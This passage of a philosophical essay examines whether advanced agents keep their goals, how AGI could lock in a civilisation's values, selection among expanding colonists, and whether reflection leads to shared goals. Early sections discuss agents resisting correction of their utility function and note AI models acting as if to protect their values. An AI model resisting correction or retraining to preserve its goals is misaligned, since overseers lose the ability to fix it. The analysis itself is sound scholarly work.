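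The agent would also resist if its designers had given it the wrong utility function and wanted to correct it. The same problem can affect an agent designed to learn its values by changing its utility function as evidence comes in. A realistic agent of this kind will want to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current function. It could therefore fix a provisional goal in place early on.

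### When desires are drawn at random

Gallow treats an unknown agent's desires as random and finds that, in many decisions, the agent would tend to prefer keeping them. In his example, an agent will soon choose between two prizes, a and b. First, it can keep its present desires or adopt new ones that would make it choose a.

If the agent cares only about which prize it gets and its desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer a or b. An agent that prefers b will keep its desires. One that prefers a will get a whether or not it keeps its desires, so it is indifferent to keeping them. If indifferent agents toss a coin, the probability of keeping the desires is ½ + ½ × ½ = 75 per cent.

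The agent might also care whether its desires have changed, which makes this a grand-world decision. Keeping them lets it choose whichever of two worlds it now prefers, while changing them leads to only one, where its new desires make it choose a. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. With nine prizes instead of two, the probability would be 9/10.

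This result is more robust than most predictions about unknown agents, because it doesn't depend on whether different ways of reaching the same end count as different outcomes. Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But he doesn't claim that agents will usually preserve their desires, because he has no way to assign probabilities to the decisions they might face.

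### When changing a goal helps to achieve it

Gallow also describes a decision in which an agent should change its goal. The agent has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. If it has 100 presses, it can never press the left button if it refuses to change its goal, but it presses it 50 times if it lets its goal switch back and forth.

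More realistic exceptions come from dealing with other agents. Suppose the gardeners could give the theorem-provers a dead planet now in return for help later. The planet would let the theorem-provers prove 100 more theorems, and giving the help would mean proving 30 fewer. If they care only about theorems, they will break their promise once they have the planet. The gardeners will foresee this and refuse the deal. Bostrom suggests that an agent in this position might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. The theorem-provers would then no longer care only about theorems, but they would prove 70 more than they would without the deal.

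Others may also reward or punish an agent for its goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If refusing would result in a million fewer paperclips and obeying in 100,000 fewer, the machine would serve its present goal better by obeying. But if it always gives in to such threats, others have a reason to make them. Whether a rational agent should take this into account, even after its capture, depends on which decision theory is correct.

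Bostrom's two other exceptions can apply to an agent on its own. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion. Storing part of its utility function may also take more resources than that part is worth. Suppose the gardeners have detailed preferences about a type of ecosystem that they have a one-in-a-billion chance of ever finding. If finding one would make those preferences worth the equivalent of a million planets in better decisions, the expected benefit of keeping them is a thousandth of a planet. If storing them takes more resources than that, the gardeners should delete them.

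In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals. The cases are therefore consistent with the standard argument's reasoning, though they show that this reasoning does not always favour keeping a goal.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) offer a more direct challenge by denying that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Defenders of instrumental convergence rely on means-rationality because they want their predictions to hold even for agents with arbitrary goals. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue that dropping a goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent has not failed to take a required means before it drops the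 goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal.

Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She never declined cake while she had the goal, and by Tuesday she had no goal that required her to accept it.

This fits the well-known "wide-scope" view of means and ends. Way explains in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that rationality requires you either to intend the necessary means to your end or not to intend the end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, you intend to stay in power and believe that you will only if you intend to kill your rival. The wide-scope requirement doesn't commit you to killing him, because you can also satisfy it by giving up the intention to stay in power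 or by revising your belief.

One objection is that these three responses do not seem equally rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving up the belief that the killing is necessary seems less rational than either of the other two. Dropping the end and taking the means may not be equally rational either. Being consistent is also different from getting what you want. Gandhi would be consistent after taking the pill, because he would want to kill and would do so, but that gives him no reason to take the pill.

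### Marian and the blue wall

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She knows this and doesn't press the button. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants to paint the wall. According to the timing argument, she is never irrational about means.

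A critic replied that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it, just as keeping her paintbrush is.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means it needs, so Marian should not throw away her paintbrush. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Marian fails to finish the wall only after she has lost the goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

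The critic answered that an agent is irrational about means if it does not take the necessary means, whether or not it later fails. This seems right. If an earthquake knocks down the wall she is painting, a painter who did everything she could has failed without being irrational. If another painter throws away her brush, believing that nobody else will do the job, she is irrational at that moment, even if a neighbour surprises her by finishing the wall. By the same test, Marian is irrational on the first day.

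The critic's reply also works for people who think that rationality applies only to one moment at a time, because the critic faults Marian for a choice she makes at a single moment. Thoma (2024) notes that many decision theorists accept this view, known as "time-slice rationality". People who reject it have another reply, based on Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it (discussed in Andreou 2023). A novelist who keeps taking one more day off might be an example, because no single day off ruins the book but the book never gets written. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she made no mistake at any moment.

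### Goals that an agent would not mind losing

The timing argument is more convincing about some goals than others. A thirsty person wants water, but would take a harmless pill that removed both the thirst and the need to drink. A parent who wants her child to be safe would refuse a pill that made her stop caring. The thirsty person wants water only as long as the thirst lasts, while the parent wants her child to be safe even if she later stops caring. Ronya's desire for cake could be like thirst, which may be why giving it up seems harmless.

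The theorem-provers could be like either of these people. If they score a future by how many theorems it contains, they would lose a lot by dropping their goal, and they are what Everitt and colleagues call realistic agents. If they mind failing to prove a theorem only when the failure happens while they still want to prove theorems, they lose nothing by dropping the goal, because such failures end when the goal does. They want to prove theorems for its own sake in both cases, so calling this a final goal doesn't tell us whether they would protect it.

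If Southan and colleagues are right, we can't infer that an agent will keep its goals just from its skill at choosing means. We would need to know something about how it was built or what else it wants. They still accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that agents will abandon their goals.

An agent could be built to keep its goals in several ways. Anyone who wants a machine to finish a thousand-year project has a reason to make it judge the future by its present goal, since otherwise it might abandon the project halfway through. Designers could also make the goal impossible for the machine to edit, so that it would persist whether or not the machine reasoned that keeping it was useful. A mind copied from a human brain might inherit attachments like the parent's. Some AI models of 2025 and 2026 have acted in experiments as if to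 protect their values, but it is unclear how generally they do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* finds that even the case for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs substantially more evidence.

Whether an agent is built to care about keeping its goal matters more the longer it lives. An agent that doesn't mind losing its goal might still keep it for a long time, because it has no particular reason to drop it. But suppose that accidents, redesigns or persuasion have a 1 per cent chance of changing the goal each century, and the agent does nothing to prevent this. After about 6,900 years, there is only an even chance that it still has its original goal, and after a million years there is almost no chance. An agent that judged the future by its present goal would have a reason to spend resources on reducing the chance of such changes.

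## Whether a whole civilisation's goals would stay fixed

A civilisation's goals can change even if every member successfully protects its own goals. Members may die and leave successors who want other things, one group may conquer another, or a minority may grow faster than everyone else.

Lock-in is a state in which a civilisation's values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make lock-in feasible for a wide variety of values. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They say little about how likely lock-in is. A locked-in society could still change in other ways. For example, a rule that parliament decides by majority vote could last for a million years while parliament's decisions kept changing.

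### How values could be locked in

Digital minds don't age, so the same ones could stay in charge indefinitely. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) imagines Stalin copying his mind into software in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. The effect of ending ageing by itself is unclear. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators fall for other reasons but the largest ideological changes follow the few who die in office.

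Rulers who died could still choose what their successors would want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences. A dictatorship could design such subjects to approve of it, so it would have little need to monitor them.

The founders' aims also have to survive in enough detail to guide decisions the founders never foresaw. Written laws preserve that detail poorly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think about a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, and MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

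Stored data decays, but error correction can repair it. Suppose a civilisation keeps three copies of a single bit, a 0 or a 1, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year. Every year it compares the copies and resets them all to the majority value. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies have flipped, and if the errors are independent, the probability of that is

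3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or about three in a trillion. After a million years of yearly repairs, the chance that the bit has ever gone wrong is still only about three in a million. Without the repairs, each copy would more likely than not have flipped at least once by then, and a vote would be nearly worthless.

A whole mind needs more copies. If it takes up 10¹⁵ bits (a round number for illustration), three copies would still leave about 3,000 wrong bits a year. With nine copies, a bit ends up wrong only if at least five of its copies flip together, and the chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years is about 1 in 8,000. Finnveden and colleagues note that some codes do the same job with much less storage than plain repetition.

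These figures depend on errors being independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside, so the copies should be far apart. Error correction also preserves any mistakes the founders made in describing their values, because all nine copies contain the same description.

Stored values have an effect only if somebody acts on them. In MacAskill's version, a dominant power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, and designs all military and police robots to obey that constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. The enforcers have to keep learning, which might gradually change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest resetting them often to an earlier, well-tested state, having less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones, and starting a fresh copy of the original mind for important decisions.

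None of this has to be ready at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to keep power for 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each period, it has an 84 per cent chance (0.99¹⁷) of surviving 17 periods, which add up to 1.3 million years. A government that ran the same 1 per cent risk every decade would have almost no chance of lasting even 10,000 years. The argument depends on each period of security making a longer one possible, and no human government has shown that it can keep this up for more than a few centuries.

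### What could undo it

Rebellions and coups usually need soldiers and police to join them or stand aside, and AI guards that shared the institution's goal would do neither. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that they share it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find this problem easier than AI developers do now, because it could ban rival systems, make do with AI of roughly human ability, and spend as much as it liked on inspecting that AI.

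Identical guards have a weakness that human guards lack. An argument or hacking technique that corrupts one copy may corrupt all of them. If it does, a million copies that have received the same message would vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Showing new information to a few copies first would help only if the others could recognise the damage. Finnveden and colleagues say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need.

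Natural disasters seem a smaller danger. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give a civilisation a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. A civilisation of machines should do better. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their harm by filling the air with dust and killing plants, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. An alien civilisation would be a much more serious shock, because it might already be stronger at first contact.

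Old goals can also take on new meanings. Suppose the gardeners lock in the protection of living planets and later learn to build entire ecosystems in software. They would then have to decide whether these ecosystems count as living. They could start a fresh copy of a founder's mind and ask, but the founder would never have heard of software ecosystems, so someone would have to explain them, and the answer might depend on the explanation. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes giving several copies the same facts in different orders and letting them debate the question.

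If the copies still disagree, the institution could refuse to consider the question, or ban the philosophy and technology that raised it. Even an incoherent set of values might last for a very long time under such a ban. But a civilisation that stopped developing technology too early could not leave Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and one that banned whole fields of study would lose knowledge it could have used to achieve its aims.

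Distance makes disagreements over what the founding values mean harder to settle. Two settlements 1,000 light years apart must decide urgent matters without consulting each other. Even with perfect copies of those values, they may build up different precedents for applying them. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the settlements could carry a procedure, fixed in advance, for resolving their differences when they meet. I think this would work for differences of detail, but I am less confident it would work if the settlements had come to interpret the procedure itself differently.

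Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could stay stable that long by stagnating. Holden Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century in history relied on lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

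Arguably, some lock-in will also happen eventually even if few people want it. If a civilisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of falling into a stable state, it will almost certainly do so within 100,000 years. But the argument holds only if stable states are much harder to leave than to enter. With a 1 in a million chance of leaving each year, civilisations would spend about 99 per cent of their time locked in. If leaving were as easy as entering, they would spend half their time locked in, and no particular set of values would last.

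### Selection among expanding groups

Where nobody has locked values in, slight differences in growth can decide which ones prevail. Suppose that 1 per cent of a civilisation's population belongs to a type that grows 0.1 per cent faster per century than the rest, and that children always belong to their parents' type. The ratio of this type to everyone else starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by 1.001 each century. The type makes up half the population when

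1.001ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.001 ≈ 4,600 centuries,

which is about 460,000 years. Another 460,000 years would take it to 99 per cent. Nobody has to fight or persuade anyone for this to happen, and historians living through it would probably never notice.

The sum assumes that growth can continue, but *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that it can't stay exponential for ever, because each colony or creature takes up space. If free territory ran out after 100,000 years, the faster-growing type would have reached only 2.7 per cent of the population. After that, it could increase its share only by displacing others.

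Selection could act faster at the edge of an expanding civilisation. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars, which go to whoever arrives first. If the colonists' values vary enough, each colony decides for itself, and expansion continues for long enough, the colonists at the leading edge will be those who sustain the highest average speed.

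For example, suppose each colony grows for 100 years and then launches 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light, and only one seed in ten survives each 10 light years of travel. Colonists who make hops of 10 light years take 120 years per hop, and each colony founds 100 new ones. Colonists who make hops of 30 light years take 160 years per hop, and each colony founds only one on average because 999 of every 1,000 seeds are lost. But the second group covers 3,000 light years in 16,000 years, while the first takes 36,000.

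Hanson's proof generalises this. If colonists at the edge could regularly increase in number, some could trade part of that increase for speed and become the new edge. A stable edge has no increase left to trade, so each colony there leaves one surviving successor on average. A colony that uses resources for pleasure, gardens or theorems moves more slowly and falls behind.

Similar pressures could act on minds that stay at home. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they displaced them because farming fed more people from the same land. Digital minds that compete for work could similarly evolve greater focus, more joy in their jobs or more fear of failing at them. Bostrom's *The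 Future of Human Evolution* (2004) raised this worry earlier. It suggested that art, play and conversation might disappear if they gave no competitive advantage, and in its most extreme case consciousness disappears too.

Many customs survive today even though they bring no competitive advantage. Assadi argues that this does not refute the claim, because technology currently changes too fast for selection to keep up, and what is advantageous in one century may be useless in the next. Once technology stops changing, selection would have unlimited time to act under the same technological conditions. This complicates the case for lock-in, which counts the end of technological change as a source of stability. Both can be true, because the end of invention removes one cause of change but gives selection more time to act in a divided civilisation.

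Some astronomers expected selection to work in the opposite direction. Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have terrible weapons, so those that live long enough to colonise the galaxy are the least likely to be imperialists. They added that the restraint would have to hold, with very high precision, for every state and every individual. This requirement seems to me the weak point in their argument, because if one group in a thousand is an exception and survives, it could end up with most of the stars.

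In recent essays Hanson has worried about too little selection instead of too much. He argues that humanity has merged many small competing cultures into a few large ones, and that war, famine and disease no longer eliminate cultures with harmful norms. Norms then change without selection correcting them, which he calls cultural drift. His main example is falling birth rates. A singleton might be especially exposed to drift because it has no rivals. But drift requires values that change as people pass them on, and exact copying is meant to prevent that.

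### Patient expanders

On Hanson's frontier, colonists are at a disadvantage if they use resources on their goals now, but not if they intend to do so later. According to Assadi, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, seems to have been the first to make this point. Happiness-maximisers could expand exactly as fast as colonists who care only about expanding, and start making hedonium once there was nothing left to claim.

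An instruction about what to build at the end would add almost nothing to a probe's load, because the probe already has to carry engines, fuel, shielding and a huge library of technical knowledge. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the happiness-maximisers would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the pure expanders had travelled 10 billion light years. That is far less than the distance between neighbouring stars. In the earlier population example, a group with an advantage of a trillionth per century would take about 460 trillion years to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half.

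So selection could strongly favour patience but barely affect which final goals patient agents have. Hanson's results also suggest this, since colonists in his model of a travelling wave have infinite patience about investments that keep up with the wave. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that if AI systems are equally good at pursuing instrumental goals whatever their final goals, values would mostly stop outcompeting one another.

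The argument can fail in several ways:

- **Expansion never ends.** With unlimited territory, even a handicap of one part in a trillion eventually becomes decisive. The universe's own expansion probably prevents this, because it puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.
- **The instruction changes on the way.** A few colonies that lose it and become slightly faster as a result could take over the frontier. Good error correction makes this unlikely but has to work in every colony.
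- **The holders can't wait.** An agent that discounts the future heavily would rather have some hedonium today than a galaxy of it in ten billion years.
- **The goal rules out the fastest methods.** The gardeners won't take living planets apart for fuel. If this cost them 0.1 per cent of their growth per century, they would be the slower group in the first calculation.
- **Conquered territory is hard to hold.** If attack is cheaper than defence, the moment when it is safe to stop competing never arrives.
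- **The race uses everything up.** Patient colonists gain nothing by winning if the fastest expansion leaves only waste behind. They do have some protection against this, since they have no reason to burn the last stars they reach.

Whether goals stay fixed also depends on how often selection happens. *Space races* notes that settlement in Hanson's model proceeds by short hops, so there are many generations and strong selection, whereas a civilisation that sends probes over very long distances has few generations. In the extreme case, every probe comes directly from the home system, and no colony has descendants that could differ from it.

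### Can paperclips compete?

According to a more recent argument, some final goals have an advantage even among patient agents. If threats can arise anywhere and help is light years away, a paperclip-maximiser has to station intelligent guards throughout its territory, because paperclips can't detect an approaching enemy or think of a response. This suggests that agents who want intelligent matter for its own sake will win, since everything they make can also defend them.

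The first half of this seems right, so a civilisation with a very dull goal might still contain a great many minds, and those far apart would come to differ as they adapted to local conditions. But they would all still be working to make paperclips, so we can't infer from it which final goals prevail.

The second half depends on how much defence is necessary. During the expansion, the paperclip-maximiser can put off making paperclips and build only probes and guards, so it is at no disadvantage. If it then has to keep 5 per cent of its matter in guards to be safe, it can turn the other 95 per cent into paperclips, and a rival made entirely of thinking matter cannot exploit this. But if safety requires 100 per cent, it must either never make paperclips or make some and lose. The theorem-provers might then do better, since computers that prove theorems in quiet times could plan a defence in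 an emergency.

Even then the advantage is smaller than it looks. The theorem-provers want the computers that prove the most theorems, and these are unlikely to be the best at defence. Computing power used for a proof can't also be used to watch for attacks, and defence needs energy, weapons and armour as well as intelligence. The argument works best for agents whose goal is satisfied by exactly what wins wars, and very few goals are like that. Hedonium would be as helpless as paperclips, so if the argument succeeded in a world of constant war, it would count against the happiness-maximisers too.

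### One power, a treaty or open competition

Whether the settlers of space would strip their surroundings or treat them sparingly depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, according to Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the outcome: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If competition is bound to decide when all three are absent, then

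P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no government) × P(no coordination) × P(no defensive advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who gives these 70, 60 and 50 per cent should therefore think an evolutionary future at least 21 per cent likely. Shulman's argument gives a reason to doubt the starting assumption, because patient groups could compete for a long time without giving up their goals. They still need a time when they can safely stop.

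A single dominant power would decide a civilisation's goals if it gained control before anyone else could move beyond its reach. Finnveden and colleagues note that it might have to prevent unauthorised space travel, since escapees could build a rival civilisation. It would also have to last. Assadi points out that a world government that dissolved after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth remains habitable. Such a power could fix almost any values, so which ones it fixed would depend heavily on who controlled it when it formed. MacAskill fears that the people most likely to become dictators are unusually sadistic and narcissistic.

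If several powers are about equally strong, a treaty could have the same effect. But one side may break its promise once it has what it wants, as in the gardeners' deal with the theorem-provers over a dead planet. If two countries avoid a war by giving the likely winner 60 per cent of the disputed resources, that country becomes stronger and can demand more. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build robots to enforce their agreements. MacAskill similarly suggests building the treaty into the goals of all military AI on both sides and letting each side inspect the other's systems.

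Inspection would have to be extremely good. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking software for verifying nuclear disarmament that would secretly let one side cheat. The winning program, as Assadi recounts, could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead. A country could then have taken credit for dismantling weapons that it still had. Greater capability would help inspectors find more of these tricks and help cheats invent better ones, and it is hard to say which side would gain more. Bostrom describes a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. Such a code needs no central enforcer, but its followers would still have to know who really follows it.

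A stable treaty fixes what its terms cover but can leave everything else open. For example, a group that wants to tend gardens and a group that wants to prove theorems might agree never to burn stars for speed, and still want different things for as long as the agreement held.

Without a dominant power or a treaty, whether goals stay fixed depends on the balance between attack and defence. If a settled star system is easy to defend, whoever gets there first can keep it, and MacAskill points out that the initial division could then last indefinitely. That division might favour the fastest colonists or, if star systems were auctioned, the richest bidders. Many goals could survive side by side, in proportions set by the politics of a short early period. If attack is easier, no group can safely devote its resources to its final goal, and groups whose scruples weaken them lose ground with every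 war.

Even this kind of competition would probably end eventually. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that, in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. A group that controlled its whole cluster of galaxies by then would never again face an outside rival, so its goals could change only from within.

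## Whether long reflection would bring civilisations to the same goals

A civilisation that no rival can reach could still change its goals by thinking about them. If every civilisation that thought for long enough ended up with the same goals, we could predict a civilisation's eventual goals without knowing its history. Theorem-provers, gardeners and happiness-maximisers would then have different goals only because some had got further in their thinking than others.

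Long reflection would bring civilisations to the same goals only if they came to agree about what is good and also wanted to pursue it. A civilisation devoted to proving theorems might become convinced that only happiness matters and still go on proving theorems, much as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. It is about people who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Such a person might fill planets with life because she thought that was best, but she would stop if she learned that something else was better. Someone who wanted living planets for their own sake would carry on, even if she had also thought they were best.

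### Reasons to expect agreement

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, which are true whatever anyone thinks. If such facts exist, minds that get better at discovering facts may discover these too, just as mathematicians on different planets would find the same prime numbers. The slow progress of ethics so far is only weak evidence against this, because, as Bostrom has suggested, human brains may be so badly suited to philosophy that even the best philosophers can barely do it.

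Some moral disputes also rest on factual errors. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could settle their disagreement.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and proposes that a superintelligent machine should begin by working out humankind's volition, meaning what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together.

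This goes beyond correcting facts. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is doing so because Steve is dangerous. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition.

The machine would act where many people's volitions strongly agreed. A firm, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a faint, confused one held by 60 per cent. The machine would leave options open where it could not predict how human values would change. The proposal therefore needs some agreement but does not predict how much there will be. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find, and he was unsure whether different definitions of volition would lead to the same result. He also considered only humans, so even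 complete success would be weak evidence about aliens.

History gives some reason to hope that civilisations would converge on the same goals. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and adopted democracy, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democratic. If education and better reasoning caused these changes, more of both might extend them.

### Reasons to expect divergence

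Moorhouse and MacAskill are not convinced by this history. The spread of liberal values may have been an accident of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War. Or industrial economies may have rewarded those values, in which case the trend could end when human labour has no economic value. Pressure to conform can also produce agreement without moral insight. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

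Much of people's agreement today is about means. People who value pleasure and people who value the satisfaction of preferences both want better medicine. With mature technology, the first group might aim for uniform bliss in which hardly any preferences remain, and the second group could regard that as a disaster.

Humans may also agree because they have not yet thought for long, and their views may move far apart with more reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk on a plane, where the expected distance between two views that start at the same point grows with the square root of time. An expected distance of 1 unit after a century would grow to 100 units after a million years.

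This model assumes nothing pulls the walkers in any direction. If good arguments pulled every view towards the same point, and pulled harder on views further from it, the gap would level off. The disagreement about convergence is largely about whether such a pull exists and whether it would be the same for every mind.

Evolution gives a reason to doubt that agreement among humans reveals moral facts. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) traces morality to a mental model that warns us when we are about to make other people angry, and to group norms over which powerful members had more say. Such a process could have given humans the same convictions whether or not those convictions were true. This evolutionary debunking argument makes human agreement poor evidence for moral facts, but does not rule them out. Agreement between unrelated species would be better evidence, although species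 that live in groups might all need rules against cheating and could agree on them for that reason alone. An intelligent species descended from solitary hunters might not share our idea of fairness.

The goals that minds start with can differ greatly even within one species. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge board of cells, each switching on or off by simple rules, would end up entirely off. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a mind could know every fact and still want only to count grains of sand.

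Agents must also decide how to reflect. They might trust their intuitions or prefer simple theories, and they might limit how much their later selves can differ from their present ones. If there are no moral facts, it is hard to see what would make one method correct. Agents can also use a method's results to justify the method. The theorem-provers might judge each argument by whether accepting it would help mathematics, conclude that mathematics matters most, and take this as proof that they had reasoned well.

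Even two groups that want only the greatest total happiness might disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are so many possibilities that the groups would be unlikely to choose the same one. They also think most experiences would yield less than half as much value as the best ones for the same resources. Two groups with slightly different ideas of bliss could therefore each think the other was wasting its resources.

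The essay's test of agreement is strict, because it requires people to achieve at least half the value of the best feasible future. Civilisations could fail that test and still agree on something more basic, such as leaving inhabited planets alone, which would greatly affect how they behaved.

### Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument about motivation

Moral realism makes agreement more likely, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it also makes people less likely to act on what they agree on. A truth about value that does not depend on what humans want would probably strike most people as very strange. Some philosophers hold that believing an act to be wrong necessarily gives you some motive to avoid it. If so, people who like their present lives have a reason not to learn the truth. Other philosophers hold that you can believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case everybody could learn the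 truth and ignore it.

If moral realism is false, what is good relative to you might be whatever you would want after ideal reflection. Your motives would then be much closer to your morality, but you would have little reason to expect your reflection to reach the same conclusions as other people's. Some readers of the essay replied that after reflecting they would still want others to get what they wanted, especially people who are like them now. The essay compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend for ever.

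The argument about motivation rests largely on how people behave today. Few people seem eager to discover that their values are wrong, and politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook. Designed minds could be different. If a civilisation's founders gave their successors the goal of doing whatever is best, the successors would have a reason to act on even a strange conclusion about what that is. But minds that want to prove theorems, and judge the future by that goal, would avoid a persuasive case for pursuing happiness instead, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Whether reflection can change a civilisation's goals may therefore depend on the goals it starts with.

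Great wealth might make people more generous, because their own needs would take up a smaller share of it. But selfish wants can be unlimited. Someone might want an ever-growing number of blissful copies of himself, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is around 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

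They also doubt that humans would converge on the same goals while aliens and artificial minds reached different ones. Shared human preferences seem too vague to determine one precise future, so something about the world itself would have to lead people to agree, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view or something in good experiences that reveals their value. That would probably affect other minds too. On this reasoning, either many kinds of beings would converge or hardly any would.

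Even a civilisation whose members would agree in good conditions may never reach those conditions. The essay lists several "blockers":

- The civilisation goes extinct.
- Competition determines the future, even though nearly everyone wants something else.
- False beliefs about non-moral matters spread more easily than true ones, and some may be almost impossible to escape.
- Lock-in happens early and puts the best futures out of reach.

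MacAskill had earlier estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent because of some of the essay's arguments, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after further analysis. These figures are personal judgements, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact numbers. He and Moorhouse place more hope in trade than in widespread agreement. A minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, might find the correct view and bargain with everyone else.

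### Trade between groups with different goals

Groups that value the same resources differently can gain from trade. In *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, for example, patient groups give up the era of stars.

Suppose there are 100 units of nearby resources available now and 100 units available only in the far future. The gardeners and the theorem-provers each own half of both. The gardeners want living planets near home, so a nearby unit is worth 9 to them and a far-future unit is worth 1. The theorem-provers can compute more with the same energy once the universe has cooled, so for them the values are reversed. Without trade, each group scores

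50 × 9 + 50 × 1 = 500.

If they swap, the gardeners own everything nearby and the theorem-provers own everything in the far future. Each then scores 100 × 9 = 900.

Trade can help a small minority even more. If the theorem-provers own only one unit of each resource, they score 10. They could trade their nearby unit for five far-future units and score 6 × 9 = 54. This would also raise the gardeners' score from 990 to 994.

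The theorem-provers would have to wait trillions of years to receive what they were promised, and the gardeners' successors might refuse to honour the bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, but they mostly imagine groups trading claims to distant resources before anyone has settled them.

Now suppose both groups are happiness-maximisers who disagree only about which experience is best. Each considers the other's hedonium worthless. Both value a nearby unit at 1 and a far-future unit at 9, and neither ever has enough. However they divide the resources, their scores add up to

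100 × 1 + 100 × 9 = 1,000,

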